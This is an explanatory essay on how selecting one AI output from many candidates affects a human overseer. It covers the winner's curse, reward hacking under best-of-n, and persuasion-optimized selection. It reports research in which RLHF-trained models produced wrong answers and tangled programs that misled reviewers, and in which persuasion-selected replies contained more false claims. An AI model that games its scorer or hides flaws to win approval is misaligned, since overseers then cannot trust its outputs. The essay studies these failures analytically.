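# What a human overseer loses when shown only the winning AI proposal

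## How one proposal is chosen before a person sees it

Artificial intelligence systems often produce several answers to a request and deliver one. A language model writes by sampling, which means it draws each word at random from a range of likely ones. Running the same request sixteen times therefore gives sixteen different texts, some better than others. Developers make use of this variation by generating a batch of answers and using some procedure to pick the one that the person receives. That person may approve it, reject it or send it back for correction without having seen the others, and sometimes without knowing that there were any.

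The *overseer* is the person who must approve, reject or correct the result. A *candidate* is one of the outputs generated for the same task. The *selector* picks among the candidates, and can be a second model that gives marks, a vote, a suite of tests, a proof checker, or a person. Most automatic selectors maximize a number, called a *proxy score* because it stands in for *true quality*, which is how good the candidate is for the overseer's purpose. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for reward models, which are built to score another model's outputs. They hold that every reward model is imperfect, partly because high-quality human ratings are scarce and partly because aims like safety are hard to turn into a number.

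A score can rise sharply without a matching gain in quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a prompt change in a production system raised an automatic judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

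Suppose the manager in charge of moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system asks an AI for a plan. The AI drafts sixteen. Eleven copy everything overnight, four move one department at a time, and one delays the move because two record formats don't match. A scoring model rates all sixteen and picks one of the overnight plans, and the manager sees only that plan. She is the overseer, the sixteen drafts are the candidates, and the scoring model is the selector. A plan's true quality depends on whether every patient's record is complete and readable the next morning, which the scoring model can't observe when it rates the plans.

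### Ways of choosing

The hospital uses *best-of-n*, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as an algorithm. It draws n candidates independently from the model, computes a proxy score for each, and returns the candidate with the highest score. For their analysis, they rescale the scores so that the model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single candidate then averages 0.5, while the highest of n averages n/(n+1), or about 0.94 when n is 16. This pull towards high scores is the *selection pressure*, and it grows with n. The winner may not rank as high in quality as it does in score, and its score tends to overstate its quality, an effect known as the winner's curse.

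Soft best-of-n, a gentler variant, chooses the winner partly by chance. Each candidate wins with a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its proxy score and λ is a setting the developer controls. With λ near zero, all sixteen hospital plans would have about the same chance of winning. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

A majority vote can choose a proposal without a scoring model. The system extracts the final answer from each candidate, counts how often each answer appears, and returns the most common one. This suits arithmetic, where two correct solutions end in the same number. Plans almost never match word for word, so somebody must first decide which differences count. If someone groups the hospital's drafts by strategy, overnight copying wins with eleven votes against four and one, but the vote doesn't determine which of those eleven drafts the manager should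 receive.

In a tournament, a judge compares proposals two at a time and updates their ratings after each match, usually with Elo, a rating system from chess. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favor of the higher-rated proposal in the next match. The ratings only compare proposals with each other, so the best of sixteen bad proposals still ranks first.

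Tests measure correctness more directly, since a program either produces the right output or fails to. But as Wahi points out, a test suite checks only some of the requirements in a specification. The hospital could try each plan on a sample of a thousand records. The overnight plans might fail if the sample included both of the conflicting formats, but otherwise all eleven could pass.

Some selection happens during training, before the system draws any candidate. The model answers, people or a reward model score the answers, and each of many updates to the model's weights makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Khalaf and colleagues start from the formula behind most of these methods, which is to raise the expected proxy score minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. They cite earlier findings that best-of-n often performs as well as this kind of training and that,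 in the limit, the two can be equivalent. In Wahi's example, a scorer rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training can then make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordier candidates, and someone revising the prompt can add an instruction to elaborate.

The practical difference for the overseer is that somebody could, in principle, retrieve the fifteen drafts rejected in best-of-sixteen, whereas training leaves no rejected drafts of this plan. If the people who rated the hospital's model during its training liked brisk, decisive plans, their taste may partly explain why eleven of the sixteen drafts schedule everything for one night.

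### What current products put on the screen

Programmers encounter best-of-n most directly, because several coding tools now run multiple agents on the same job in parallel. Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, introduced automatic judging in version 2.2, in December 2025. After all the agents finish, a judge evaluates every solution and picks a winner, and a comment explaining the choice appears in the winning agent's chat. A Cursor employee told users that the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the existing code to confirm that the solution is correct. It does not specifically optimize for code size, style, architecture or cost, even if the programmer cares about them.

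By April 2026, version 3 of Cursor had returned some of the choice to the user. Its best-of-n command runs one task on several models that the user lists (three in Cursor's example), and a parent agent comments on the results. The user then picks one or asks to have parts of several merged. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, no change reaches the main copy of the code until the user has chosen. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also leave the choice to the user. OpenAI's *Command line options* gives a range of one to four attempts for a task that runs on the company's servers, with one as the default. The company's announcement, quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited users to "pick the best approach."

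Other coding tools keep less. Bernstein, a small tool for coordinating coding agents, makes parallel attempts only at tasks tagged as complex or ambiguous. *Best-of-N delegation* describes how Bernstein scores each candidate on whether the tests pass, whether the code is free of style errors and how large the change is, and adds marks from a language model that follows a rubric. Bernstein then merges only the winner and automatically cleans up the losers' working copies. Mux, a tool from Coder, accepts requests for the best of three, five or ten attempts, and the parent agent then synthesizes "the strongest result" from them. The synthesis may include something from a losing attempt, but a reader would have trouble telling which attempt each part came from.

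Programmers have good reasons to let a tool do the comparing. One Cursor user wrote that parallel agents sometimes generate wildly different file names and structures and that "comparison is difficult for a human reviewer". Four versions of a change mean roughly four times the reading, and most programmers run an agent to save time.

AI research assistants work with far more candidates and show more of them. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that proposes scientific hypotheses and can explore thousands of research directions. One agent generates hypotheses and another reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons and simulated scientific debates. An evolution agent refines and combines the top hypotheses, so most later candidates are built from earlier winners. Finally, another agent writes a research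 proposal for the scientist to review.

Scientists use the system through an experimental tool, Hypothesis Generation, which shows them much more than the final proposal. According to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, the report includes a full leaderboard of proposals, ranked by Elo rating and sorted into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable". Google also offers businesses a simpler agent for generating ideas, which lists them from highest to lowest rank, according to Google Cloud's *Ideate with Idea Generation agent*. In May 2025 Google Cloud said this agent produces 100 to 200 ideas in a few minutes. Someone facing a list that long will probably start at the top and stop well before the end. If so, ranking has much the same effect as deleting the lower-ranked ideas.

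Even a full leaderboard can leave out how many drafts reached the same proposal. In the version for Google's cloud customers, an agent removes duplicate hypotheses using a map of how similar they are, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*. This spares the reader a good deal of repetition, but if a system treated the hospital's eleven overnight plans as duplicates, it would show that copying overnight was one of the options, not that eleven of the sixteen drafts had proposed it.

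In February 2025, Google Research found that answers with higher Elo ratings were more likely to be correct on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. A new research hypothesis has no answer key, so this result is only indirect evidence that higher-rated hypotheses are better.

Some general-purpose chatbots have parallel reasoning modes. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributed Deep Think's results on hard benchmarks to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. The user gets one answer and is not shown separate proposals to compare.

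### A selector that cannot be fooled

All of these products depend at some point on the judgement of a model or a person, which can be wrong. A *sound* checker, by contrast, never accepts a candidate that lacks the property it checks for. The difference grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a selector wrongly accepts one flawed candidate in a hundred, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. Among sixteen flawed candidates, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. Among a hundred it is 63%, and among a thousand it is close to 100%. With a sound checker, the chance stays at zero however many candidates there are.

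Mathematics has such checkers, and in September 2026 one of them checked the result of a very large search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a motion that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, under a smooth outside force. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 running at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results.

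The agents within a group could talk to one another, and OpenAI's staff did a good deal of selecting during the run, so it was not a best-of-10,000 selection. The staff gave separate groups different official versions of the problem, two that required a proof of smoothness and two that required a disproof. After a smaller team of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. Later they used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the others. A poor choice at any of these steps could have wasted time or prevented the discovery, but Lean would still have rejected a false proof.

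A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true loses very little by seeing only the winning proof. The millions of messages, the abandoned approaches and the groups that tried to prove the opposite don't affect whether it is true. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that such certification "all but guarantees its correctness". People still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the question they meant to ask.

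Other questions do involve the discarded material. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using on a related one. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release, and says it offered to show them all of its prompts. The prompts might help settle who had an idea first, which Lean cannot do.

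Few overseers have a selector this good. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that writing a machine-checkable proof was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and that several other recent AI results in mathematics have come with one, so the situation in mathematics is improving fast. But a hospital has no formal statement of what makes a good migration plan. Software could verify parts of a plan, such as whether the record count is the same before and after the move. Someone would still have to judge whether the night shift can cope and whether each field means the same thing in the old and new systems.

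### What the hospital's manager does not see

The manager has one overnight plan to approve or refuse. She does not know that the system wrote sixteen, or that a scoring model picked this one. A vote or a trial run on real records could have chosen the same plan, and a trial run would have been much better evidence. She has none of the scores, so she cannot tell whether the winner beat the best of the department-by-department plans by a wide margin or by almost nothing. The fifteen losing plans are gone, including four that describe a different way of doing the job. The objection about the record formats is gone too, because it appeared in only one of the losing drafts.

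There are reasons to hide all this from her. Reading sixteen plans would take an afternoon, and ten of them largely repeat the one she has. She also has no practice in using the scoring scale. The lone draft may be wrong, too. The model could have misread a specification, and the scoring model could have marked the draft down for that. A technician with both format specifications could probably check this in an hour, but nobody has a reason to ask one.

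## Why the winning score overstates quality

The manager's plan won because the scoring model gave it the highest of sixteen scores. A plan can score high because it is good, because the scoring model overrated it, or both. Picking the highest score favors both good plans and overrated ones, so the winning score tends to overstate the plan's quality even if the scoring model is right on average. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

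### How much of a top score is error

Each candidate's score can be treated as its true quality plus an error. In this example, quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average 0 across all drafts, so the scoring model has no overall bias.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error.

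With a hundred candidates, the winning score averages 3.55 and the winner's quality averages 1.77. Selection has helped, because a random draft's quality would average zero. But the overstatement has grown from 1.25 to 1.77, and a perfect scorer would have reached the same quality with only sixteen candidates.

If quality and error vary by different amounts, the expected quality of a candidate is

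average + (variance of quality ÷ variance of score) × (score − average).

The fraction in brackets is the *shrinkage factor*, also called the scorer's reliability. It is 0.5 in the example and approaches 1 as the errors become small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the overstatement for language models and credits the underlying result to Smith and Winkler, who described it in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. They were writing about decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

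If all the scores are equally reliable, the selector was right to choose the top-scoring draft, because it still has the highest expected quality. The overstated score becomes a problem when the manager has to approve or refuse that draft. Suppose the hospital should go ahead only with a plan whose quality is above 2. A plan with a score of 2.50 has only about a one in seven chance of being that good.

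A pass mark can also make scores overstate quality when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. If developers keep the change only when the measurement shows an improvement, the measurements that pass overstate the change's effect by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. A tool that redrafts a plan until its score passes would have the same problem.

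Hu and Tang also measured the overstatement. They had models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school arithmetic problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang then measured real accuracy on another 600 questions that played no part in the selection. The final version's score exceeded its real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Some of this gap comes from reusing the same questions in every round, which doesn't happen in a single best-of-sixteen choice.

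The apparent gains could be almost entirely false. GEPA is a published tool for improving prompts. With 16 questions to select on, its reported gain on the bank queries was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. When Hu and Tang started it from a prompt that was already good, the reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

### When more candidates make the winner worse

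In the normal example, the score overstates quality, but every extra candidate still improves the expected result. Reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, requires a different kind of error.

Suppose the scoring model has a fault, and one draft in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. Everything else is as before. The averages are then as follows.

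| Candidates | Winning score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 10.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

With sixteen candidates, the fault hardly ever appears. With a thousand, at least one draft triggers it about 63% of the time, and that draft wins even if it is mediocre. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented a similar rise and fall in 2023 when they optimized against learned reward models.

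The winner's quality depends heavily on how common extreme scoring errors are. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that quality has an upper limit and that errors do not depend on quality. They prove that with normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards that limit as candidates are added. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose extremes are more common, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are more common still, it eventually falls back to the average. A very high score is then almost no evidence of quality, because it is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good candidate. If poor candidates receive more erratic scores than good ones, even normal errors can make the winner worse than a candidate picked at random.

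Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about the shape of the curve. As n grows, they state, the true quality of the best-of-n winner either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows four regimes, which depend on how quality changes with score at the bottom and the top of the ranking:

- If quality rises with score at both ends, more candidates keep helping.
- If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the result is reward hacking, with a best value of n in between.
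- If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the winner gets worse before it gets better, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".
- If it falls at both ends, any selection does harm.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. The faulty scorer in the table is a counterexample. Quality rises, falls and then rises again, because among 10,000 drafts about ten trigger the fault and the selector takes the best-scoring of those. (Capping quality at plus or minus 10 would make it bounded, as the theorem requires, without changing the figures.) Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds in this case. They show that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the curve of true quality against score rank. The four regimes hold when the curve of quality against rank has at most one turning point.

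Selection can do damage even though best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model. The usual measure of the distance is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely selection makes each text it delivers. Wahi gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n and credits it to Beirami and colleagues. At n = 16 this is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a typical winner is about six times as likely to come out of the selection as out of a single draw. No text becomes more than sixteen times as likely. But Wahi argues that distance alone cannot show how much harm selection does, since even a small shift may favor texts that the scorer rates too highly by mistake. In the table, the fault affects one draft in a thousand and about sixteen winners in a thousand at n = 16. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the faulty plans would do to the hospital.

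### What happens with real scorers

Real scorers show both patterns, though outright reward hacking seems less common. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were better than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One of those six scorers worked best when choosing between only two programs, and choosing among 32 lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness. With three others, picking by score was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than picking at random.

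Averages can also hide the problems on which selection fails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the side with the higher average score usually wins. With many, the side whose scores vary more has the advantage, because it produces more extreme scores. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, they overtake the correct ones at roughly

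n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and those of wrong answers 1.5. If correct answers average 2 points higher, the top wrong score catches up with the top correct score at about 3,000 candidates, but if the gap is 1 point, that takes only about seven. The formula is approximate, especially for numbers as small as seven, but it shows that modestly weakening the scorer can let wrong answers catch up after far fewer candidates.

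Yano and colleagues tested for this pattern on mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 responses each. In about 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average while wrong ones varied more. With one small reward model, raising the number of candidates from 32 to 8,192 still increased overall accuracy from 32.6% to 37.3%. On the problems the researchers had identified as cases of reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. A fall is expected on problems chosen this way, so the figures are weak evidence of how common reward hacking is. They do show that adding candidates can improve accuracy overall and make it much worse on a particular problem, so the overall gain is little assurance to a manager who is approving a single migration.

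The chance that at least one of n candidates is correct rises quickly with n, while the chance that an imperfect scorer picks a correct one rises more slowly, if at all. In the same experiments, Yano and colleagues found that this gap often widens as n grows. With more candidates, the system may therefore be more likely to produce a correct answer and discard it.

### Choosing more cautiously

One remedy is to sample fewer responses. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method that finds the best n, or the best setting for soft best-of-n, but it needs a set of responses whose true quality somebody has already measured. In one of their tests, the scorer was wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen setting raised true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n.

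The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues works without such labels, estimating from the scores alone which group of candidates is probably correct. It stops sampling when the other group seems about to score higher. With the small reward model, at the largest budget, the rule used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to only 7.9%.

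Another approach lowers the score of any response that looks unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on typical responses to predict how the reward model represents them internally. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge well, so the selector subtracts a penalty from its score. This is *pessimistic* selection, since it assumes that scores are too high where the reward model is least reliable.

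Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on answers from a model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On school arithmetic, ordinary best-of-n reached a peak accuracy of 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a set of harder and more varied problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with ordinary selection, but only to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response gave 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on those problems.

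One example is an arithmetic problem in which Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. The response halved David's amount instead and reached the wrong answer in neat, numbered steps. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

However, familiarity is an imperfect guide to quality. The hospital's only draft about mismatched record formats is also unusual, so a pessimistic selector might rank it even lower, making the manager less likely to hear of the problem.

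### What the manager would need to correct the score

Suppose the system did show the manager the winning score, and it was 78 out of 100. If the scores for this job averaged 60 and the shrinkage factor was 0.5, the plan's expected quality would be 60 + 0.5 × 18, or 69. If they averaged 40 and the factor was 0.2, it would be about 48. She cannot tell which figure, if either, is right without knowing how the scores were distributed and how reliable the scorer is.

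The number of candidates, n, does not appear in this calculation. Once the overseer has the score, the average and the shrinkage factor, the expected quality is the same whether the plan beat one rival or a thousand. Knowing n is useful when she lacks some of these. If she sees no score, n still indicates how high in the ranking the winner probably stands. A very large n also means that rare scoring faults have had many chances to occur.

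The losing candidates could supply much of this information. Their scores give the average and the spread, and if the scorer marks each candidate on many separate items, the marks also show how much of the spread is noise. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor this way. In one set of runs with 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them brought the average to within 0.6 points of the truth. The estimate from any single run was imprecise, so the method would work better for a tool's developer with many runs than for a manager with one.

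It also cannot remove a mistake that all the candidates share. If the scoring model overrates every overnight plan by the same amount, comparing the eleven overnight plans with each other will not expose the error. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking. An error that raises only the overnight plans' scores is worse, because it may decide which strategy wins.

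The most direct correction is to evaluate the winner again with a test that had no part in choosing it. The new errors are independent of the old ones, so the new score is right on average, though it can still be far off in a single case. In the normal example, the error in one fresh score has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.71 for the original score after shrinkage. Using both scores reduces this to 0.58.

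Hu and Tang tested this remedy by scoring the first and latest versions of the instructions on 64 fresh questions, which cost a tenth as much as the search. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many of the gains. They estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

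The hospital could get a fresh evaluation by running a trial migration on a sample of real records. A second opinion from the same scoring model probably wouldn't count as one, since the model could easily repeat its first mistake. The winning plan alone gives the manager none of the information they need. It would read the same whether it was chosen from two candidates or two thousand, and whether the scorer was excellent or nearly useless.

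### Whether a good enough scorer solves the problem

A developer might answer that a better scorer would make the correction too small to matter. The arithmetic supports this. If the shrinkage factor is 0.95 instead of 0.5, the winner of sixteen has a score only about 0.09 too high instead of 1.25. Hu and Tang's larger test sets removed most of the overstatement, and in most of Gui and colleagues' pairings the top-scoring responses were better than average. For routine work with a well-tested scorer, showing the manager a correction might only distract her.

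But a scorer's reliability depends on which candidates it compares. Suppose its errors have a variance of 1. Across all the projects a hospital might consider, the quality of plans could easily have a variance of 19, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.95. Sixteen drafts of one migration plan by the same model are much more alike. If their quality has a variance of 1, the factor falls to 0.5 with the same scorer. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the candidates were rewrites of a single instruction, and with 16 test questions the winner's real lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. A scorer's accuracy on a broad benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the gap between two drafts of the same plan.

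Nearly all of this evidence also comes from tasks with an answer key, because researchers need one to measure true quality. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. The hospital could compare the scores of its past plans with their outcomes, but it would learn only about the plans it carried out, and few hospitals migrate their records often enough to make many such comparisons.

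Even a scorer's good record covers only the values of n, the number of candidates, that somebody has tested. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until n approaches a thousand. A developer could test a scorer thoroughly with 16 or 32 candidates, find that more was always better, and then raise n to several thousand when sampling became cheaper. The earlier tests would not have shown how the scorer behaves with that many candidates.

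## When the selector rewards persuasiveness

So far the scoring model's mistakes have been random errors or rare faults, but a scorer that has learned from people's approval makes a different kind of mistake. Many reward models are trained on people's ratings or comparisons of answers and learn to predict which answers people will prefer. Such a model tends to be wrong about the same answers as the people it learned from. If the hospital's scoring model learned from plans that managers had approved, it may predict quite well what the manager will like, which can differ from what will work.

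### Being right, being approved and being persuasive

A migration plan is *right* if it does what the hospital needs, and *approved* if the manager accepts it. Its *persuasiveness* is how likely it is to win a judge's agreement, whether or not it is right. Persuasive, approved plans are usually right, because a plan with obvious holes convinces nobody. But a plan can be persuasive and approved without being right if it has a *hidden flaw*, a defect that the selector and the overseer are both unlikely to notice. For example, an overnight plan might ignore the mismatched record formats. A technician with both format specifications would probably find that flaw, so whether a flaw is hidden depends on who reviews the plan and what information they have.

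Suppose the system writes 100 plans. Sixty are sound, 30 have flaws that a reviewer would see, and 10 have hidden flaws. The selector has learned to detect the flaws reviewers see, so it discards the 30. That leaves 70 plans, 10 of them flawed. The flaw rate has fallen from 40% to about 14%, but the reviewer will miss all the flaws that remain.

The selector still has to choose among the 70. Suppose 30% of the plans with hidden flaws reach the top score and only 10% of the sound ones do, because sound plans include their drawbacks. A sound plan might include a warning that the wards will lose access to records for six hours and that two clerks must check the mismatched entries by hand. A plan that doesn't account for the mismatched entries has no such warning and reads better. Three flawed plans and six sound ones then share the top score, so a third of the top scorers are flawed.

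| What the manager receives | Flawed, if she approves everything | Flawed, if she rejects visible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A random draft | 40% | 14% |
| A top-scoring draft | 33% | 33% |

Selection has helped a little if the manager approves whatever arrives. If she reads carefully, it has more than doubled the flaw rate compared with reading random drafts until one passed her inspection. Inspecting the top scorers changes nothing, and it may give her false confidence because every plan she reads looks good.

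The 30% and 10% are invented, and the result depends on their ratio. If plans with hidden flaws are r times as likely as sound ones to reach the top score, the flawed share of the top scorers is r/(r + 6). When r is 1, the share stays at 14%. If candor about drawbacks made plans more convincing and r fell to one third, the share would drop to about 5%, and selection would help the careful manager too.

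### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a selector that rewarded only persuasiveness. Across three experiments, most of the nearly 77,000 UK adults who took part discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

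Some conditions used best-of-n sampling with persuasiveness as the proxy score. At each turn the model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and a reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. The reward model had been trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move.

Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, selection moved opinions a further 2.32 points, while the share of the models' checkable claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 points. A language model with web search judged accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The effect of the smallest model tested this way rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of a much larger commercial model.

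The most advanced commercial models gained less. Selection had no detectable effect on them in the experiment with 12 replies and added 0.80 points in the one with 20, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models answer more consistently, so the reward model had less to choose between. That seems plausible, though the two experiments also used somewhat different models. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their reward model compared only replies written under the same instructions, and that it might have achieved more by choosing among different strategies.

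Training the open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had the opposite result. Persuasion did not rise significantly, and accuracy went up by 4.89 points. The conversations they copied may have been more accurate than what these models wrote on their own.

The right instructions added about as much persuasiveness as selection did among the open-weight models. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions 2.29 points further than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The researchers also used statistical predictions to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These contained 22.1 checkable claims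 on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. That is roughly six or seven false claims per conversation instead of one, along with about three times as many true ones.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a large model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues read this as some evidence that people respond to the number of claims, and that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more of them. The fabrication test is weak, since the instruction barely changed how much the model got wrong.

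If inaccuracy is a by-product, a selector that rewards persuasiveness does not select for falsehoods, but listeners do not filter them out either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Reactions like these would give a reward model very little information about accuracy.

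Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be little help to a hospital whose manager approves the plan the same afternoon. However, unlike the participants, she has a stake in the outcome and can ask a colleague to check a claim.

A developer can also reward more than whether the model changes someone's mind. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models on persuasive success alone substantially increased misaligned behavior, because the reward did not distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones. Both conduct and persuasiveness could improve when training combined explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded. Some of the dishonesty therefore seems avoidable.

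### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how models get people to approve wrong answers, which is different from changing their political opinions. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model to produce more of what people are predicted to approve. The study kept three measures separate: correctness, the verdict of a person working under a time limit, and an automatic imitation of that verdict, which the researchers used for training.

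They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected in an earlier experiment on persuasive advisers, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

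Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether an output was produced before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialized reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
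| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. Reviewers judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and they could pass every test a reviewer wrote. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, those models misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong.

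The experiment has since come under serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, even though it cannot learn to answer correctly.

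Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was not its only cause. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. They did not retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut off and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code.

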